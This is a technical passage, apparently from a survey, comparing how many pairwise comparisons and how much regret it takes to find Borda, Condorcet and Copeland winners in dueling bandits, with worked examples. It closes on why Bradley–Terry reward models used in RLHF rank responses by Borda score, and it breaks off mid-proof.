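comparisons. The theorem requires at least four options, δ of at most 0.15, and win probabilities that all lie between 3/8 and 5/8.

The limit on win probabilities matters because lopsided contests can make the problem much easier. In Dey's circle with one result reversed, the winner's Borda score is only 1/(K−1) above most of the others, so random duels would take on the order of K³ comparisons. But when every result is certain, a learner who knows this can learn the whole matrix by comparing each pair once, which takes K(K−1)/2 comparisons. Random duels need more comparisons because the learner ignores which opponent it drew.

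### Equal score gaps, unequal costs

*Sparse Dueling Bandits* also compares two matrices with nearly the same score gaps. In both, options 1 and 2 are far better than the rest, and option 1's score is about ε/(K−1) higher than option 2's, where ε is a constant such as 0.2. In one matrix, this lead comes from a single opponent. Options 1 and 2 are even with each other and beat the rest with probability 3/4, except that option 1 beats the last option with probability 3/4 + ε. In the other matrix, option 1 does about ε/(K−1) better than option 2 against each opponent.

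Suppose the learner knows the matrix but not which option is which. If the lead comes from one opponent, the learner can first duel each option with 32 log(K/δ) random opponents, which is enough to discard all but the top two. It then duels both of these with each of the other options about 1/ε² times and looks for the one opponent against which their results differ. The total number of comparisons grows only as K log K. With 100 options, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the first stage takes about 24,300 comparisons and the second about 4,900.

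If the lead is spread over all the opponents, no single opponent gives a large difference to look for. The difference in every contest is about 0.002. Detecting a difference that small takes on the order of 1/0.002², or about 245,000, comparisons, and knowing the matrix in advance barely reduces that number.

The paper then argues that a learner who doesn't know the structure needs on the order of K² comparisons even for the easier matrix. It cites its lower bound theorem, but that theorem only covers entries up to 5/8, and this matrix has entries of 3/4. The argument does work if the 3/4 entries are replaced with 0.6 and ε is at most 0.025.

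In two collections of web-search data, the paper found that a few well-chosen opponents were enough to show that the Borda winner was better than another option. Its algorithm, Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity, assumes this and compares the leading options by how they perform against a small set of opponents. This can save many comparisons, but the algorithm's guarantee depends on the assumption.

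### The Condorcet winner

The same paper argued in 2015 that Borda was more practical when there are many options, because the best known guarantees for finding a Condorcet winner grew at least as fast as K². It also called this growth necessary, but it cited only the methods known at the time, and better ones exist.

Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, find the Condorcet winner with an average of about

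(K/Δ²) × (log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ))

comparisons, where Δ is the smallest gap between any two options. They use knockout tournaments and repeat each duel until one option is clearly ahead. The other options can form cycles, and the learner can even get their contests wrong, because only the contests that involve the Condorcet winner matter. In a knockout, the Condorcet winner plays at most one contest per round, so the learner only has to keep the error probability small for each round, not for each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs. About half the options drop out in every round, which keeps the total proportional to K. Wang and Ding also prove that if every gap equals Δ, no method can manage with fewer than about (K/Δ²) × log(1/δ).

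The drawback is that Δ includes gaps between losers. If two losers are nearly even, the learner may make a very large number of comparisons in a duel that doesn't matter. In the ten-design example, eight of the designs are exactly even, so a duel between two of them might never end. Wang and Ding have a version that avoids this problem, but the learner must be given a lower limit on the gaps between the winner and the other options so that it can stop a duel that has gone on too long.

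A more precise answer depends on how the learner proves that an option is the Condorcet winner. The direct way is to show that it beats each of the others. For a Condorcet winner c this costs about

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/(gap between c and i)², summed over all other options i.

Saad and colleagues credit Arnab Maiti and colleagues (2024) with a method that achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors. In the ten-design example, c beats all nine opponents with a gap of 0.01, so each contest takes 1/0.01² = 10,000 comparisons, for a total of 90,000. The counts in this and later examples leave out constants and the factor log(1/δ).

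If the learner knows that a Condorcet winner exists, it can instead show that every other option loses to at least one opponent. Any opponent will do, so the learner needs the fewest comparisons when it uses the one that beats the option most often. The eight weak designs lose to b every time, a gap of 0.5, so ruling them out takes 1/0.5² = 4 comparisons each, or 32 in total. Design b loses only to c, and showing that takes 10,000 comparisons. The total is 10,032, about a ninth of the number needed for the direct proof.

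Saad and colleagues show that no method that works for every matrix with a Condorcet winner can do better than this on average, apart from constants. The direct proof needs just as few comparisons when the Condorcet winner is also the strongest opponent of every other option, as it is under strong stochastic transitivity.

### Finding the strongest opponent

The indirect proof takes few comparisons only if the learner knows which opponent to use, and finding a strong opponent takes comparisons too. Saad and colleagues analyse this trade-off. For each losing option i, choose a number s(i) and let g(i) be the gap in its s(i)-th heaviest defeat. The learner will settle for any of option i's s(i) strongest opponents when proving that i loses to someone.

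*Certification* means confirming these defeats once the learner has found the opponents. It costs

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/g(i)².

*Search* comes first. About s(i) of the K options are suitable opponents, so the learner has to try around K/s(i) of them, and each trial takes about 1/g(i)² comparisons. This costs

Σ K/(s(i) g(i)²) + log(1/δ) × the largest of the terms K/(s(i) g(i)²).

The added term allows for the chance that any one search may need many more comparisons than usual. Many searches are very unlikely to do so at once, so the term only has to cover the search that needs the most comparisons.

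With a small s(i), certification takes fewer comparisons because the learner waits for a heavy defeat, but the search takes more. Apart from logarithmic factors, Saad and colleagues' algorithm automatically uses as few comparisons as the best balance of the two or the direct proof, whichever needs fewer.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 options and the Condorcet winner beats each of the others by a gap of 0.01. The direct proof takes about 10 million comparisons. Suppose each loser also loses to 100 other losers by a gap of 0.4, beats another 100 by the same gap and is even with the rest. Certification then takes about 6,200 comparisons and search about 62,000. If each loser instead lost to only one other loser by that gap, certification would take the same number, but search would take about 6.2 million, because the learner would have to find that one opponent among about a thousand.

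In each round, the algorithm drops the lowest-scoring eighth of the remaining options. An option's score has two parts. For the first, the algorithm searches all K options for a strong opponent and estimates how badly the option loses to it. This part alone could cause the Condorcet winner to be dropped, because a nearly even result against some opponent looks much like a narrow defeat. The second part is therefore a low but not extreme result against the remaining options, between the worst eighth and the worst quarter. The Condorcet winner's result at this point is positive, while many losers have a negative one. After the last round, the algorithm checks whether it has enough evidence for either kind of proof, and if not, it doubles its budget and starts again.

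Search is sometimes unavoidable. Given any reliable method and any matrix without ties, Saad and colleagues construct another matrix with the same Condorcet winner and the same values of s(i) and g(i), on which the method has a probability of at least δ of needing about as many comparisons as their formula gives. The hard matrix depends on the method, because a different method might happen to try the right opponents first. The original matrix may also be easier. In the ten-design example, the formula gives 100,000 comparisons for finding the one design that beats b, which is more than the direct proof takes. But b wins every duel with the eight weak designs, so a few duels with each are enough to show that all eight lose to b. A learner can then concentrate on b and c, and needs only about 10,000 comparisons even without being told in advance which designs to compare.

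Zohar Karnin proposed an earlier method in 2016, which looks for strong opponents and then verifies the defeats. As Saad and colleagues describe it, log(1/δ) multiplies only the comparisons needed for certification, not the rest of the method's average total. This makes the method close to ideal when δ is extremely small. But its bound also has a part that doesn't depend on δ and grows at least as fast as K², and this part dominates when there are many options. In simulations with 100 to 900 options, the number of comparisons rose much faster for Karnin's method than for Saad and colleagues' method.

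Karnin bounds the average number of comparisons, while Saad and colleagues give a number that the learner exceeds with probability at most δ. The two can differ by a factor as large as K, because a method that is quick on average may occasionally take extremely long. A firm that must set a budget in advance needs the second kind of guarantee. But as Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out, a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ doesn't bound the average, because it puts no limit on the remaining runs.

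### Testing whether there is a Condorcet winner

The indirect proof works only if a Condorcet winner exists. If there might be none, ruling out every option but one doesn't show that the last one wins, since it may lose to someone too. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues, in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits*, study learners that must either name the Condorcet winner or report that there isn't one. When there is a winner, they prove that such a learner needs at least on the order of

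log(1/δ) × Σ 1/(gap between the winner and i)²

comparisons, which is the cost of the direct proof. In the ten-design example, a learner who can't assume that there is a Condorcet winner therefore has to pay about 90,000 instead of 10,000.

The algorithm follows the best procedure for error-free comparisons, a knockout followed by a check of the champion, but repeats each duel until the result is clear. It needs K−1 wins by the same option to name a winner, and one defeat for each of the K options to report that there is no winner. Because either answer depends on at most K results, the algorithm can allow an error probability of about δ/K for each pair, whereas checking the whole matrix would require δ divided by the number of pairs. If every gap exceeds h, the total number of comparisons is at most of order K log K × log(1/δ)/h², which is within a factor of log K of the best possible.

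The test can also run in the background on comparisons that another algorithm has chosen. This is useful because an algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner exists may name one even when there is none, and its output would not reveal the mistake.

### The Copeland winner

Zoghi and colleagues propose two algorithms for finding a Copeland winner. Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) keeps a range of plausible values for every entry in the matrix. In each round it picks an option that would have the most wins if all its uncertain contests went its way. It then tests that optimistic count by picking an opponent that could beat the option, from those whose contest with it is still undecided. If a Copeland winner has L losses, any option with L + 1 losses can't be one. For each losing option, CCB therefore stores L + 1 opponents that seem to beat it and returns to them to confirm that the option isn't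 a winner, so it doesn't have to settle all of that option's contests.

CCB's guarantee still includes a start-up cost of order K², so Zoghi and colleagues designed Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB) for larger problems. SCB resembles the method of random duels for Borda. It picks a random opponent for an option, but repeats the duel until it is clear who beats whom, and only then records a 1 or a 0. The average of these numbers estimates the share of opponents that the option beats. When L is small, the expected number of comparisons is at most of order

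H × (L + log K) × log(1/δ),

where H is the largest value, over all options i, of the sum of 1/(gap between i and j)² over its opponents j. If all the gaps are the same size, H is proportional to K, so the cost is not much more than linear in K.

This doesn't contradict the quadratic result for error-free comparisons, because every option in Dey's circle has (K−1)/2 losses. When the winner has few losses, few other options can have nearly as few, since at most 2L + 1 options can have L losses or fewer. If m options have at most L losses each, they have at most mL losses in total. Each of the m(m−1)/2 contests among them produces one of those losses, so m(m−1)/2 is at most mL, and m is at most 2L + 1.

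Near-ties are the main difficulty. SCB has to settle every contest it samples, so it may use most of its comparisons on two losing options that are almost even. CCB can often detect that such a contest won't affect the result. For their search-engine data, Zoghi and colleagues calculate that a bound based on the smallest gap in the matrix would be tens of thousands of times larger than the one they prove for CCB. Both guarantees assume no exact ties, so neither applies to the ten-design example.

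Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, work out the minimum evidence a learner needs. Suppose that reversing every result in some set would put a rival ahead of a Copeland winner. The learner must have enough comparisons on those contests, taken together, to make it very unlikely that all the results are wrong. This has to hold for every rival and every such set. The theorem is about regret over a very long run, but the reasoning also applies to naming a winner. It also shows that the learner needs to find only one Copeland winner.

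One of their examples shows why finding a Copeland winner can take more comparisons than finding a Condorcet winner. Option 1 beats options 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.6, and those three beat one another in a cycle with probability 0.9. A learner who knows that there is a Condorcet winner only has to confirm the cycle, which proves that options 2, 3 and 4 each lose to another option. The number of comparisons this takes scales with 3/0.4², or about 19. A learner looking for a Copeland winner needs more evidence, because the cycle also gives each of those options a win, and option 1 might have fewer wins than they do. It has to examine option 1's own contests, where the gaps are only 0.1. By Komiyama and colleagues' criterion, the corresponding figure is then at least about 160.

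In the five-option example, A is the sole Copeland winner with three wins. To prove this, a learner needs these results:

| What the learner must show | Contests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A has at least three wins | A beats B, C and D | 3 × 400 = 1,200 |
| B, C and D each have a loss besides the one to A | D beats B, B beats C, C beats D | 400 + 6.25 + 400 = 806.25 |
| E has at least two losses | B beats E, C beats E | 6.25 + 100 = 106.25 |

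The total is about 2,113 comparisons. Showing only that A is one of the Copeland winners, possibly tied with others, takes about 1,206. B, C and D each lose to A, and E loses to B, which is enough to limit each of the four to three wins.

If D beat B with probability 0.501 instead of 0.55, proving that A is the sole winner would take about a million more comparisons, even though A isn't in that contest. The number needed to show that A is one of the winners wouldn't change.

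### Comparing the costs

In the ten-design example, the Borda winner b takes by far the fewest comparisons to find. Its score is 0.433 above c's and 0.5 above those of the other designs, so the sum is 1/0.433² + 8/0.5², or about 37. The corresponding figure for c is between 10,000 and 90,000. The gap is so large because b's many easy wins give it a big lead in average win rate, while c beats every opponent by a tiny margin.

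Finding the Borda winner can also take far more comparisons than finding the Condorcet winner. Suppose option 1 beats each of nine others with probability 0.6, option 2 beats each of the remaining eight with probability 0.624, and those eight are even with one another. Option 1 is the winner by all three definitions. Proving directly that it is the Condorcet winner takes 9/0.1² = 900 comparisons. But its Borda score is 0.6, and option 2's is 0.5991. Option 1 gains 0.2 on option 2 from the contest between them, then loses 0.024 to it against each of the other eight, or 0.192 in all. Dividing the remaining 0.008 by nine opponents gives a score gap of less than 0.001, so finding the Borda winner takes about 1.27 million comparisons.

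| | Borda | Condorcet | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten-design example** | 37 | 90,000 by direct proof, 10,000 with the strongest opponents known | at most 90,000 |
| **Reverse case** | 1,270,000 | 900 by direct proof, 620 with the strongest opponents known | at most 900 |
| **Five-option example** | 91 | no winner exists | 2,113 for the sole winner, 1,206 for a possibly tied one |

The upper limits for Copeland hold because an option that beats every other is also the Copeland winner. The learner doesn't have to settle contests between the other options, so ties among them don't matter.

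These sums leave out constants, which could matter in a close comparison, but in the reverse case the difference is large. All its win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, so the lower bound from *Sparse Dueling Bandits* applies. With δ = 0.05, any method that reliably finds the Borda winner without knowing anything about the matrix needs at least 32,000 comparisons on average. A learner who knows that some option beats every other with a gap of at least 0.1 can find this Condorcet winner with 1,980 comparisons. The learner runs a balanced knockout with 220 comparisons in each of the nine contests. Option 1 plays in at most four of them, and by Hoeffding's inequality its total chance of being eliminated is below 5%.

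Knowing that the Condorcet and Borda winners are the same option can save many comparisons. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 with probability 0.51 and each of eight weak options with probability 0.9, while option 2 beats each weak option with probability 0.8 and the weak options are even with one another. Strong stochastic transitivity holds, so the Condorcet winner is also the Borda winner. A learner who knows this can look for the option with the highest average win rate. Option 1's average is 0.09 above option 2's, and the whole search takes only about 163 comparisons. The learner would otherwise have to find out which of options 1 and 2 beats the other, which takes about 10,000.

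Many of the large numbers come from telling apart options that are almost equally good, which a learner may not need to do. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe guarantees that accept any option within a margin ε of the best. In the reverse case, if a Borda score within 0.001 of the highest is good enough, either option 1 or option 2 will do. The learner then only has to rule out the other eight, which takes about 500 comparisons.

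For the Condorcet winner, one such guarantee accepts any option that loses to the winner by a gap of less than ε. This can let in poor options. In the ten-design example, c beats every other design by a gap of only 0.01, so with ε = 0.02 all ten designs qualify, including the eight that always lose to b. SCB can also look for an approximate Copeland winner, one with only slightly more losses than the best. But near-ties still take many comparisons, because SCB has to determine which option wins each contest it samples.

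## Regret when the algorithm aims at one winner and is scored by another

Regret is the learner's total loss from playing options other than the best one, so it depends on the definition of the winner. Researchers usually prove a guarantee for one definition at a time, and that guarantee may be of little use if another definition determines the losses that matter.

### Three ways to charge for a round

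Suppose the learner plays options x and y. If c is the Condorcet winner, the Condorcet regret for that round is

½ (P(c,x) + P(c,y) − 1),

which is the average of c's gaps over x and y. If b is the Borda winner and s(i) is the Borda score of option i, the Borda regret is

s(b) − ½ (s(x) + s(y)).

If a is a Copeland winner and C(i) is the share of opponents that option i beats, Zoghi and colleagues define the Copeland regret as

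2C(a) − C(x) − C(y).

Komiyama and colleagues use half this amount, which makes it an average like the other two. In all three formulas, the total depends only on how often the learner plays each option, not on how it pairs them. Once the learner has settled on one option, it plays that option against itself in every round, and each round adds the option's full shortfall to the total.

| Example | Option played every round | Costs nothing by | Cost per round by another criterion |
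|---|---|---|---|
| **Five-voter** | A | Condorcet | 0.1 by Borda |
| | B | Borda | 0.1 by Condorcet |
| **Ten-design** | c | Condorcet | 0.433 by Borda |
| | b | Borda | 0.01 by Condorcet |
| **Five-option** | A | Copeland | 0.2375 by Borda |
| | B | Borda | 0.5 by Copeland |

In the ten-design example, choosing c for a million rounds gives a Borda regret of 433,000, while choosing b for a million rounds gives a Condorcet regret of only 10,000. The Condorcet regret is small partly because it depends only on contests with c. It is 0.01 per round for b and for each of the eight weak designs, although b beats those eight every time.

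### Why no algorithm can do well by both

Suppose x is the only winner by one criterion and y is the only winner by another. Over T rounds, the learner fills 2T places. Let d be the smallest shortfall, by the first criterion, of any option other than x. Each place that goes to another option adds at least d/2 to the first regret. If that regret totals R, at most 2R/d places go to other options, and x gets all the rest. Let e be x's shortfall by the second criterion. Each place that x fills adds e/2 to the second regret, which is therefore at least

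e (T − R/d).

If R grows more slowly than T, the term R/d eventually becomes negligible compared with T, and the second regret grows in proportion to T. Lowering the first regret therefore raises the minimum possible value of the second. In the ten-design example, d = 0.01 and e = 0.433, so an algorithm with a Condorcet regret of 1,000 after a million rounds has a Borda regret of at least 0.433 × 900,000, or about 390,000.

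The argument also works when several options tie for first place, as long as no option wins by both criteria. Zoghi and colleagues drew random subsets of their 136 search rankers and found that the Copeland and Borda winners did not overlap in 49% of cases. In those cases, low regret by one criterion rules out low regret by the other.

Even when one option is both a Copeland and a Borda winner, a Copeland algorithm can have high Borda regret if other options tie for Copeland winner. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.51, B beats C with probability 0.6 and C always beats A. Each option beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners. C is also the Borda winner, with a score of 0.7, so playing C forever incurs no regret by either criterion. But a Copeland algorithm only has to find one Copeland winner. If it settles on A, whose Borda score is 0.255, its Borda regret is 0.445 per round.

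### When both criteria have the same winner

If both criteria have the same single winner, an algorithm that keeps playing it will eventually stop adding regret under either criterion. But the algorithm plays other options while it learns, and the regret from those plays can differ greatly between the two criteria.

Condorcet and Borda regret are easiest to compare if we follow Suk and Agarwal and average each Borda score over all K options, counting 1/2 for an option against itself. This multiplies every difference between scores by (K−1)/K. Under the general identifiability condition, the winner w does at least as well against every opponent as any other option does, and Condorcet regret is at most K/2 times Borda regret. This is because the Borda shortfall of option i is the average of P(w,j) − P(i,j) over all options j, and none of these terms is negative. The terms for j = w and j =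 i both equal the gap between w and i, P(w,i) − 1/2, so the average is at least 2/K times that gap.

Without the condition, the ratio can be much larger. Consider the earlier example where the Borda winner is much harder to find than the Condorcet winner. Option 1 wins by both criteria and beats option 2 with probability 0.6, but its Borda score is less than 0.001 higher than option 2's. Choosing option 2 for a million rounds therefore gives a regret of 889 by the usual Borda formula and 100,000 by the Condorcet formula.

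There is no such limit in the other direction, even under the general identifiability condition. Suppose w beats r with probability 0.51 and beats each of eight weak options with probability 0.9, while any two options other than w are evenly matched. Playing r then incurs a Condorcet regret of 0.01 but a Borda regret of 0.322, because w has a Borda score of 0.821 and r has 0.499. As w's chance of beating r falls towards 1/2, the Condorcet regret falls towards zero, but the Borda regret stays above 0.32.

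Ordinary ballots can produce these numbers. For example, 49% of voters could rank r first, w second and the weak options below, while 40% rank w first, the weak options next and r last. Then 10% rank the weak options first, followed by w and then r, and 1% rank w first, r second and the weak options below. All the win rates match if the weak options appear in every order equally often.

This example also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so that condition isn't enough either. What it lacks is a triangle inequality on gaps. This says that if i ranks above j and j above k, the gap between i and k is at most the sum of the gap between i and j and the gap between j and k. In the example, w leads the weak options by 0.4, but w leads r by only 0.01 and r doesn't lead the weak options at all. (Suk and Agarwal write the inequality with win probabilities in place of gaps, but in that form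 it always holds, because the two probabilities on the right are each at least 1/2.)

With both conditions, Borda regret is at most twice Condorcet regret. Let g be the gap between w and the option i that the learner plays, and consider each term P(w,j) − P(i,j) in i's Borda shortfall:

- If j ranks below i, the triangle inequality says that w's gap over j is at most g plus i's gap over j. The term is therefore at most g.
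- If j ranks between w and i, the term is w's gap over j plus j's gap over i. By strong stochastic transitivity, neither is more than g, so the term is at most 2g.
- If j is w or i, the term is exactly g.

No term exceeds 2g, so the average doesn't either. The same bound holds for the usual Borda score, which leaves out an option's comparison with itself, because the K terms add up to at most 2(K−2)g + 2g = 2(K−1)g, and dividing by K−1 gives 2g.

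The Bradley–Terry model meets both conditions, because the logistic curve flattens as the difference between two options grows. If the data fit that model, an algorithm guaranteed to have low Condorcet regret is therefore also guaranteed to have low Borda regret.

### Preferences that change from round to round

The tastes of a website's users may change from hour to hour. Preferences that may change arbitrarily are called adversarial. Regret then compares the learner with the single option that would have been best over the whole run.

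With K options and T rounds, the best possible guarantee grows as √(KT) for Condorcet regret and as K^(1/3) T^(2/3) for Borda regret. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) proved the Borda rate. For ten options and a million rounds, these rates give about 3,200 and 21,500 ignoring constants, or about 12,650 and 171,000 with the constants in the published bounds. For Copeland regret, as we saw earlier, no learner can guarantee better than growth in proportion to T.

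The Condorcet rate is the same as for ordinary slot machines, and a simple construction explains why. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, let two ordinary bandit algorithms play against each other. Each chooses one of the two options, and whichever loses the duel records a loss of 1. The two losses in a round always add up to 1. If both algorithms had chosen some fixed option k instead, each facing the other's actual choice, their expected losses would have added up to

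P(x,k) + P(y,k) = 2 − P(k,x) − P(k,y).

The difference is P(k,x) + P(k,y) − 1, which is twice the Condorcet regret with k in place of c. So the regret of the pair is the average of the regrets of the two bandit algorithms, and any guarantee for them also applies to the pair. Earlier work had used the same construction, but only in narrower settings.

Borda regret has no such shortcut, because a duel between two good options may give no information about which has the higher average win rate. Saha and colleagues prove their lower bound with half the options good and half poor. Good options beat poor ones with probability 0.9, and options in the same half are evenly matched. One good option, unknown to the learner, beats the poor ones with probability 0.9 + ε. The learner can find it only by playing good options against poor ones, and each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret, even if the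 learner already knows which options are poor.

Finding the best option takes on the order of K/ε² of these duels, which add regret of the same order. A learner that skips this search and plays any good option loses on the order of ε per round, or εT in total. The hardest case for the learner is when the two losses are equal, at ε = (K/T)^(1/3). Both are then on the order of K^(1/3) T^(2/3). With ten options and a million rounds, ε is about 0.02.

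The preference matrix in this proof never changes, so fixed preferences don't improve the worst-case rate. The proof does need at least three options. With only two, every duel between them is directly informative, and the regret it adds shrinks with the difference between them. Under the Condorcet formula, the learner could play any of the good options with no regret, because the best one only ties with the other good ones.

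The triangle inequality on gaps rules out matrices like this one. If the preferences in every round satisfy it along with strong stochastic transitivity, and the same option is always on top, Saha and Gaillard's algorithm, Versatile-DB, also has Borda regret of order √(KT). This follows from the factor of 2 proved above. Saha and colleagues left open whether the faster rate is possible for structured preferences in which the options' underlying scores may change arbitrarily.

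Over a short run, regret that grows linearly in T can be smaller than the √(KT) that the general Condorcet guarantee allows. In the ten-design example, a learner that commits to the wrong winner and always plays b has Condorcet regret of 0.01T, which is less than √(KT) until T reaches 100,000.

### Learning Borda scores while playing

Saha and colleagues' algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, adapts a standard method for adversarial slot machines. In each round it draws both options, independently, from the same probability distribution q. If x beats y, it gives x a credit of

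1 / (K q(x) q(y)).

All other options, and x itself if it loses, get no credit. The division corrects for how often each pair comes up. The chance of drawing x and then y is q(x) q(y), so these factors cancel in the average, and x's expected credit is the sum of P(x,y) over all y, divided by K. This is x's Borda score with the comparison of x with itself included. The algorithm then makes each option's probability of being drawn grow exponentially with its total credit.

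If some q(y) were close to zero, a single win over y would receive an enormous credit, and the estimates would be too erratic to use. Dueling-EXP3 therefore makes a fixed fraction of its draws completely at random. With ten options and a million rounds, the recommended fraction is about 2.8%. The algorithm keeps drawing poor options until the end, which adds regret in every round, but without the random draws it couldn't keep estimating the scores.

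Its expected regret is at most 6 (K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound apart from the constant and the logarithmic factor. A modified version adds a small bonus to each option's credit and has a similar bound that holds with high probability, not just on average.

Suk and Agarwal study a stricter measure that compares the learner with the current winner in each round. If preferences stay fixed within each of L phases, the best regret rates are √(LKT) for Condorcet and L^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) for Borda. They treat the Condorcet problem as a weighted Borda problem with all the weight on the unknown winner. Under the general identifiability condition, their algorithm can then ignore changes of winner that hardly affect performance, without knowing in advance how many changes will occur. But the conversion makes the regret bound grow faster with T, as it does for Borda. Even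 with a single phase, the bound is of order K^(2/3) T^(2/3), or about 46,400 for ten options and a million rounds, compared with 3,200 for the direct approach.

### Rates when preferences are fixed

If the matrix never changes and the winner has a clear lead, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. The rates below leave out constants.

| | Rate | Meaning of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| **Condorcet** | (K/Δ) log T | The winner's gap over each other option |
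| **Borda** | (K/Δ²) log T | The winner's lead in Borda score |
| **Copeland** | (K log K/Δ²) log T | The smallest gap between any two options |

The Copeland rate is for Scalable Copeland Bandits, the second algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues, and assumes that the winner loses to few others.

For Condorcet regret, ruling out an option takes 1/Δ² duels, and each duel adds only about Δ to the regret, as explained earlier. If the gaps differ, the total regret is the sum of log T divided by each gap. Versatile-DB was the first algorithm to reach this rate for every matrix with a Condorcet winner, and it does so without needing as input whether preferences are fixed or adversarial.

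For Borda, the duels that separate the top options may each add a constant amount of regret however small Δ is, so the factor of 1/Δ² remains. Saha and colleagues reach this rate by playing random pairs until one option's average is clearly above the rest, and then playing that option against itself. Dropping weak options earlier wouldn't improve their bound, because the opponent still has to be random. With ten options and Δ = 0.1, K/Δ is 100 and K/Δ² is 1,000.

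These rates don't mean that Borda regret is always larger. In the ten-design example, the Condorcet gaps are all 0.01, so the factor that multiplies log T is 9/0.01 = 900. The lead in Borda score is 0.433, which gives a factor of only 10/0.433², or about 53.

For Copeland regret, Komiyama and colleagues worked out the smallest possible factor for each matrix. Over 10,000 random sets of 16 search rankers, it averaged about 670. The guarantee for their practical algorithm, ECW-RMED, has a factor of 730, while the guarantee for Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) has a factor of 880,000. CCB's guarantee must be very loose, because in simulations with 16 rankers and no Condorcet winner, its regret was only a little over three times that of ECW-RMED.

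### One framework, two algorithms

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* covers both the Condorcet and the Borda criterion for a learner that shows m options at once and sees only which one wins. The "both worlds" in the title are fixed and adversarial preferences, not the two criteria. The paper gives a separate algorithm for each criterion, so the user still has to choose which criterion to use.

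The Condorcet algorithm, MetaDueling, fills all m places with copies of two options. Some contests are therefore between identical copies, which pulls the observed win rate towards 1/2. With four places, an option that wins 60% of duels appears to win 56.7%. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, never by more than half, so the winner stays the same and an ordinary dueling algorithm can use the results directly. With Versatile-DB as that algorithm, MetaDueling achieves the best regret rates for both fixed and adversarial preferences.

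The Borda algorithm, SA-MiDEX, starts by assuming that preferences are fixed. It compares every pair, then tests the remaining candidates against random opponents and drops those that are clearly behind. If any pair's results drift from the early estimates during this testing, it switches permanently to a version of Dueling-EXP3. Its adversarial guarantee matches the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, only when T exceeds K⁴, which means more than 10,000 rounds for ten options and more than 100 million for a hundred.

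The guarantee for fixed preferences is less secure, because it requires that the algorithm never switch by mistake. The early estimates contain some error, so a pair that the algorithm compares often enough will seem to have drifted even if nothing has changed. The paper calculates that this happens after about (log T)² comparisons, and its proof gives no reason why every pair would stay within that number. Small gaps make a mistaken switch more likely, because the algorithm needs more comparisons before it can drop an option.

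### Condorcet algorithms with no Condorcet winner

The rates for Condorcet regret with fixed preferences assume that a Condorcet winner exists. Komiyama and colleagues explain what can go wrong without one. They use their four-option matrix from the discussion of Copeland costs, in which option 1 beats the other three and those three form a cycle. RMED2FH, an algorithm with optimal Condorcet regret, concentrates on the three contests in the cycle and identifies option 1 as the winner.

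The conclusion is correct for this matrix, but the cycle would be the same if option 1 lost to all three of the others. Option 1 would then have no wins and the others would have two each, yet an algorithm that relied on the cycle alone would still choose option 1. Its regret would be 4/3 per round by the Copeland formula of Zoghi and colleagues. A Copeland algorithm avoids this mistake because it has to check option 1's own contests.

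Zoghi and colleagues tested this risk on search data. They chose five rankers, none of which beat all the others, and simulated duels between them in runs, the longest lasting at least 20 million rounds. The regret of RUCB, a Condorcet algorithm, grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while CCB had the lowest regret of the six algorithms. Komiyama and colleagues used larger sets of rankers from the same data and found that both RUCB and RMED1, a close relative of RMED2FH, had large regret when there was no Condorcet winner.

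Versatile-DB behaves differently, because its √(KT) guarantee holds against every fixed option, whether or not there is a Condorcet winner. If the matrix is fixed, no option can beat the learner's choices by much on average over a long run. The shares of play must therefore approach a maximal lottery, a random choice among the options that no other choice beats on average. In the five-option example, there is only one such lottery:

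| Option | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of play** | 22.4% | 6.9% | 1.7% | 60.3% | 8.6% |

The learner would mostly play D, which is neither the Copeland winner nor the Borda winner. The mixture of options it plays has an even chance of beating each of the five options, so its Condorcet-style regret is zero. Its regret per round is 0.175 under the Borda formula and 0.43 under the Copeland formula. This doesn't violate the algorithm's guarantee, which concerns a different kind of winner.

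A Copeland algorithm is safe to use when there may be a Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only Copeland winner, and every other option beats at least one fewer opponent. Under the halved formula of Komiyama and colleagues, each place in a comparison that goes to another option adds at least ½ × 1/(K−1) to the Copeland regret. It adds at most ½ × ½ to the Condorcet regret, since no gap exceeds 1/2. Condorcet regret is therefore at most (K−1)/2 times Copeland regret, so if Copeland regret grows only with log T, Condorcet regret does too.

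The evidence is mixed on whether an algorithm that doesn't assume a Condorcet winner has higher regret when one exists. When Zoghi and colleagues chose five rankers that included a Condorcet winner, CCB did slightly better than RUCB. But when Komiyama and colleagues tested algorithms on search rankers with a Condorcet winner, RMED1, which assumes that there is one, had the lowest regret.

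## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers often tune language models on human comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a number called its reward. They usually fit it as a Bradley–Terry model, with the reward as the number r. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

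With enough data and no limit on the rewards it can assign, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, even if nobody chose Borda's definition of the best response.

### Why rewards follow the Borda score

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Take one prompt, and suppose that labelers prefer response i to response j with probability P(i,j). The developers draw both responses independently from a pool in which response j has share w(j). They have unlimited data, and each response can have any reward. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. With σ for the logistic function, this amounts to minimizing a loss to which the pair i and j contributes

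−P(i,j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)) − P(j,i) log σ(r(j) − r(i)),

weighted by how often the pair comes up. As r(i) rises, this expression changes at the rate σ(r(i) − r(j)) − P(i,j), which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out over all of i's opponents, so

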